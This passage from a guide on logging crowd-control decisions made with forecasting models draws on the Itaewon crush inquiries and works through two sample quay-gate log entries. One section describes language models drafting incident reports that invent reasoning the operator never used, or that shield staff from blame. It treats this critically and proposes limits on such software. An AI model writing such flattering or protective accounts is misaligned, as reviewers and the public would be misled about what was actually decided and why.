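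### What investigators asked about Itaewon

After a disaster, investigators want to know which warnings arrived, who saw them, and why people did or didn't act. The answers can take years, as they have for the 2022 Halloween crush in Seoul. The official death toll rose to 160 in June 2026, when the government recognised as a victim a rescue volunteer who had since died (Han, 2026, *Itaewon crowd crush death toll rises to 160*).

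Itaewon police received 11 emergency calls about dangerous crowding between 6:34 p.m. and 10:11 p.m. (The Korea Times, 2026). The crush began at 10:15 p.m.

The police response to the calls is still in dispute. The police had said they responded to four of the 11. In October 2025 a government audit found that the local police box had sent officers once and had falsely recorded action on the other ten calls, according to The Asia Business Daily's *No Security Deployed in Itaewon Due to Presidential Office Rally Management*. A year later a special investigation commission concluded that none of the 11 calls had led to a dispatch, according to Park (2026) in *We Might Be Crushed to Death*. These findings are interim, and the commission's mandate runs until September 2027, as Hyun (2026) reports in *'44 minutes before rescuers reached her'*.

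Officials higher up were also slow to pass on information. The audit found that two of the five staff assigned to the district's situation room, including the disaster management officer, were out removing leaflets from a wall. A colleague who stayed behind took calls about the crush but began reporting it only after the interior ministry issued an alert. According to the commission, the ministry took 43 minutes to recognise the situation and inform its minister.

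The audit found that so little was done because police commanders had given priority to rallies near the presidential office and nobody had written a crowd plan, as the police had in 2020 and 2021. The commission counted 120 officers in the area, of whom 49 were narcotics detectives and none belonged to a crowd-control unit. At a hearing in March 2026, an officer from the precinct argued that the calls were appeals to the whole organisation and that crowd control needs planning. The former head of the Seoul police's emergency control room blamed a lack of reports from the scene.

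None of this shows that a forecasting model would have prevented the deaths. People in the crowd had already given the warning, and the police had no crowd-control unit there to act on it. The commission concluded that proper rescue and emergency medical work might have saved some victims, but this finding concerns the response after the crush began.

The police box that made the ten false entries was responsible both for acting on the calls and for recording that it had acted. To avoid the same problem on the quay, the crowd manager's log should show the gate as closed only when the steward at the gate confirms it.

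### What the decision log should contain

A decision log is the record, made at the time, of what was known, what was decided and why. JESIP's *Joint Decision Log* (2016), a template, has boxes for the situation, the risks, the policies considered, the options, the decision with its rationale, and a later review. It also asks for the names of those who decided and of whoever wrote the entry. It has no box for a forecast, so an event team needs to add some fields:

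- the forecast and explanation exactly as the screen showed them, with the time they appeared and the time the operator acknowledged them
- the model version and the time of the newest data
- missing readings and any warnings on the screen
- the action, including a decision to do nothing, with the times of the order and its completion
- the operator's own reason, with the time they gave it

The software should save the first three automatically, whatever logs the law requires. It needs to keep an image of the screen because running the model again later may not reproduce it. The supplier may have retrained the model, and programs often calculate attributions from a random sample, which can differ each time. The acknowledgement matters because an alert displayed at 20:00 may not have been read until 20:03.

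The field where the operator records the reason for a decision must start empty. If the software fills it with the model's explanation, every entry will agree with the model, and nobody will be able to tell what the operator thought.

Under JESIP's *Joint Decision Logging* (2022), staff should make each entry at the first reasonable opportunity and explain any delay of more than a few minutes. They should record facts rather than interpretations, and cross out mistakes with a single initialled line instead of erasing them. In an electronic log, the equivalent is a correction that leaves the original visible.

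JESIP's doctrine says that people may be unable to record their joint assessment early in an incident, but that later scrutiny concentrates on the earliest decisions. A crowd manager who is closing a gate can't type a paragraph, but ten seconds on a recorded radio channel is enough, and a trained log-keeper can write it up. The College of Policing asks only for a record in proportion to the seriousness of the situation, so not every glance at the screen needs an entry. For the quay, that could mean recording every closure and every alert above the threshold.

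### Two entries for the quay

Here is the entry for a closure. The checks and the call to the police take four minutes, as planned.

| Field | Entry 14: closure |
|---|---|
| Forecast shown | 20:00:05. With gate open: 5.1 at 20:15, 57% chance of passing 5.0. Plan: close at 5%. Too late after 20:08. Image saved. |
| Explanation shown | "A ferry is in and the exit is slow." "Why?" list not opened. |
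| Model and data | Version 3.2. Newest count 20:00:00. No missing readings or sensor warnings. |
| Acknowledged | 20:00:15, crowd manager. |
| Checks | 20:01. Camera operator, who hadn't seen the forecast, counted about 3,100 people. Passengers still coming off the ferry. |
| Options rejected | Leave gate open: risk far above the plan's threshold. Wait for another forecast: uses time the gate needs. Extra stewards: can't arrive before 20:15. |
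| Decision | 20:04. Close gate, divert people at junction. Police commander agreed. |
| Operator's reason | 20:04, by radio. "The exit queue isn't moving and the ferry is still emptying. I don't see this easing by itself." |
| Expected result | Peak of 4.4 at 20:10. Approach stays below 2.0 until 20:15. |
| Completed | 20:08. Gate steward confirmed. |
| Review | 20:15. Quay 4.0, approach 1.8. 20:20. Arrivals down to 80 a minute; gate reopened, people admitted in groups. |
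| Names | Crowd manager and police commander. Log-keeper wrote the entry at 20:06 and added the results at 20:21. |

A reviewer can also use the entry to find improvements. The call to the police took most of the four minutes before the order, and the delay raised the chance of exceeding 5.0 from 3% to 16%.

On another evening the crowd manager decides to ignore the forecast. At 20:00 the quay again holds 3,000 people, but only 110 arrive each minute while 60 leave. The model predicts that a ferry will bring another 1,450 people between 20:05 and 20:15.

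| Field | Entry 22: forecast ignored |
|---|---|
| Forecast shown | 20:00:05. With gate open: 5.2 at 20:15, 63% chance of passing 5.0. Plan: close at 5%. Too late after 20:07. Image saved. |
| Explanation shown | "Ferry due at 20:05 with 1,450 passengers." |
| Model and data | Version 3.2. Newest count 20:00:00. No missing readings. Ferry time taken from the timetable. |
| Acknowledged | 20:00:20, crowd manager. |
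| Checks | 20:01. Harbour office reports that the ferry has turned back with engine trouble. 20:02. Camera shows it heading away. |
| Options rejected | Close gate: holds about 110 people a minute outside to prevent a surge that isn't coming. |
| Decision | 20:03. Leave gate open, against the forecast. Police commander informed. |
| Operator's reason | 20:03, by radio. "The forecast includes a ferry that isn't landing. Without it I make it about 3.8 at 20:15." |
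| What would change this | The ferry returns, or the quay reaches 3,800 people. Check again at 20:06, while closing would still work. |
| Completed | No order given. |
| Review | 20:06. Ferry out of sight, arrivals steady. 20:15. Quay 3.7 and no longer rising. |
| Names | Crowd manager. Log-keeper wrote the entry at 20:05 and added the results at 20:16. |

The crowd manager's sum is easy to check. A net gain of 50 people a minute for 15 minutes brings the quay to 3,750. With the usual standard error of 0.6, the chance of passing 5.0 is about 2%, so leaving the gate open was consistent with the safety plan even though it went against the screen. The entry would justify the decision equally well if a second, unannounced ferry had docked at 20:10.

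People seldom think to record a decision to do nothing. If an alert above the threshold passes its deadline without an order, the software should therefore open an entry and prompt staff for the reason once the situation is calm.

### Reasons made up afterwards

Pressure to soften the official account can begin soon after an event. Minutes obtained by the Itaewon commission show that officials at a government meeting the day after the crush discussed replacing "disaster" and "victims" with "accident" and "deceased" (양, 2026, *이태원특조위, 尹정부 '참사'→'사고' 용어 바꾼 회의록 확보*). Park reports that the commission found the interior minister had worried at this meeting that the state could be held accountable.

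A record can be wrong even if nobody lies. Stress affects memory, and a crowd manager who learns that the quay nearly passed its limit may sincerely but wrongly remember having been certain. The safest protection is to record the reason for a decision before the outcome is known. Anyone can add to the record later with a new timestamp, but the first version stays.

Language models make it easier to write an account that makes a decision look better than it was. In the interviews by Fennedy and colleagues, some air traffic controllers hoped that an AI system would help with reports, and two said it "could write it in a way that protects me". Two also insisted on keeping their own point of view in the report. The controllers were talking about an imagined tool, so their remarks don't show that anyone has used one to cover up a mistake. One controller wanted help because people in shock find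 it hard to put their thoughts into words.

The danger is a report that is better reasoned than the decision was. Suppose a language model drafts this for the closure at 20:04:

"After reviewing the contribution of each input, the crowd manager concluded that closure was the proportionate response."

It reads well, but the log shows that the crowd manager never opened the "Why?" list. A reviewer who caught this might then distrust a perfectly sound decision. Language models are still useful for transcribing radio messages and putting entries in order. A tender could limit them to that:

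"Software that drafts incident reports shall use only the decision log and recorded messages, and shall show the source and time of each statement. It shall quote the operator's reason unchanged and shall not supply a reason if the log has none."

### Following the model because it is easier to defend

Good records can push crowd managers towards agreeing with a model even when they have reason to doubt it. Managers can defend following a wrong forecast by citing it, but if they overrule a correct one, they take the blame alone and the log contains a saved image of the warning they ignored.

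How often this happens in control rooms is unknown. The closest evidence from Fennedy and colleagues is that, during live work, some controllers preferred solutions their colleagues would readily accept, partly because they would have less to explain. This finding concerned teamwork rather than AI, but a forecast visible to everyone in the room could easily have the same effect.

Many logs would make the problem worse because operators have to give a reason only when they disagree with the forecast. The organiser should ask for a reason either way, and "the model forecast it" shouldn't be enough. A better reason for following the forecast would be "the plan's threshold was passed, and the camera showed the exit blocked". Reviewers should also examine some of the wrong forecasts that staff followed, as strictly as the ones staff overruled.

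The safety plan can help by stating that the crowd manager may depart from it for a recorded reason. The College of Policing similarly says that officers may reasonably depart from police policy if they have a good rationale. For example, a crowd manager could justify ignoring an alert because a ferry had turned back, but not because of a hunch that the night would go well.

The density estimates that crowd managers write down before looking at the screen can reveal a habit of deferring to the system. If a manager's own figures often differ from the system's but the manager always acts on the system's, somebody should ask why.

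### What to tell the public

The College of Policing suggests that officers ask, "Could I explain my action or decision to the public?" Most people at a closed gate want to know where to go and how long it will take. They can't use the 57% figure, and arguing about it would delay the queue.

At the junction, stewards and signs could use this message:

"The way to the quay is closed because too many people are arriving at once. Please follow the stewards to the north landing, which is a ten-minute walk away. We will give the next update at 20:20."

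"Closed" is better than "closing soon", which gives people a reason to run. A brief, true reason also helps. "Due to an incident" could make people fear an attack, and "the quay is full" would sound false to anyone who can see gaps in the crowd. In the message, the crowd manager promises an update rather than a reopening time, because they can keep that promise. People already on the quay need a different message, saying that the exit is open and they can stay or leave.

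Travellers need to hear about a diversion in time to change their plans. If trains are going to skip a station, passengers need to know while they can still get off or change trains at an earlier stop, and they need a route that also works for wheelchair users. The police, the railway and the organiser should all give the same directions.

If people ask whether a computer closed the gate, staff should say that they used a forecast and that a person made the decision. Blaming "the system" would be inaccurate and would leave the public with no one to hold responsible.

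### Defending a closure after which nothing happened

The next morning a trader complains that the organiser closed the gate for nothing. It would be tempting to reply that the closure saved lives, but nobody can know what would have happened with the gate open. The organiser could publish this instead:

"We closed the quay gate from 20:08 to 20:20. Our forecast gave a 57% chance that the quay would exceed its safety limit by 20:15, and staff saw on camera that the exit was blocked. Under our safety plan, we act when that chance reaches 5%. About 900 people waited outside, and stewards sent about 900 others to the north landing. We can't be certain that the quay would have exceeded its limit."

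The statement gives the reason for the closure without claiming that the closure was a success. Before the season starts, the organiser should explain that a 5% threshold will lead to many closures that later look unnecessary. At that point traders can still argue about the threshold, and nobody is angry about a particular evening.

The counters before the junction can provide some further evidence. If they show that people kept coming at 200 a minute, another 1,000 would have reached the quay between 20:10 and 20:15. They would have raised the 4.0 recorded at 20:15 to 5.0, exactly the limit. The estimate is rough, since some people might have turned back when they saw the crowd, but it supports the decision better than the absence of injuries does.

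The organiser should admit the mistake rather than defend the closure if the log shows that a counter had stopped and nobody checked a camera. The same applies if the gate stayed shut for half an hour after the ferry had emptied and the quay had cleared. The original order may have been sound, but the crowd manager would need a separate reason for each extra minute of closure.
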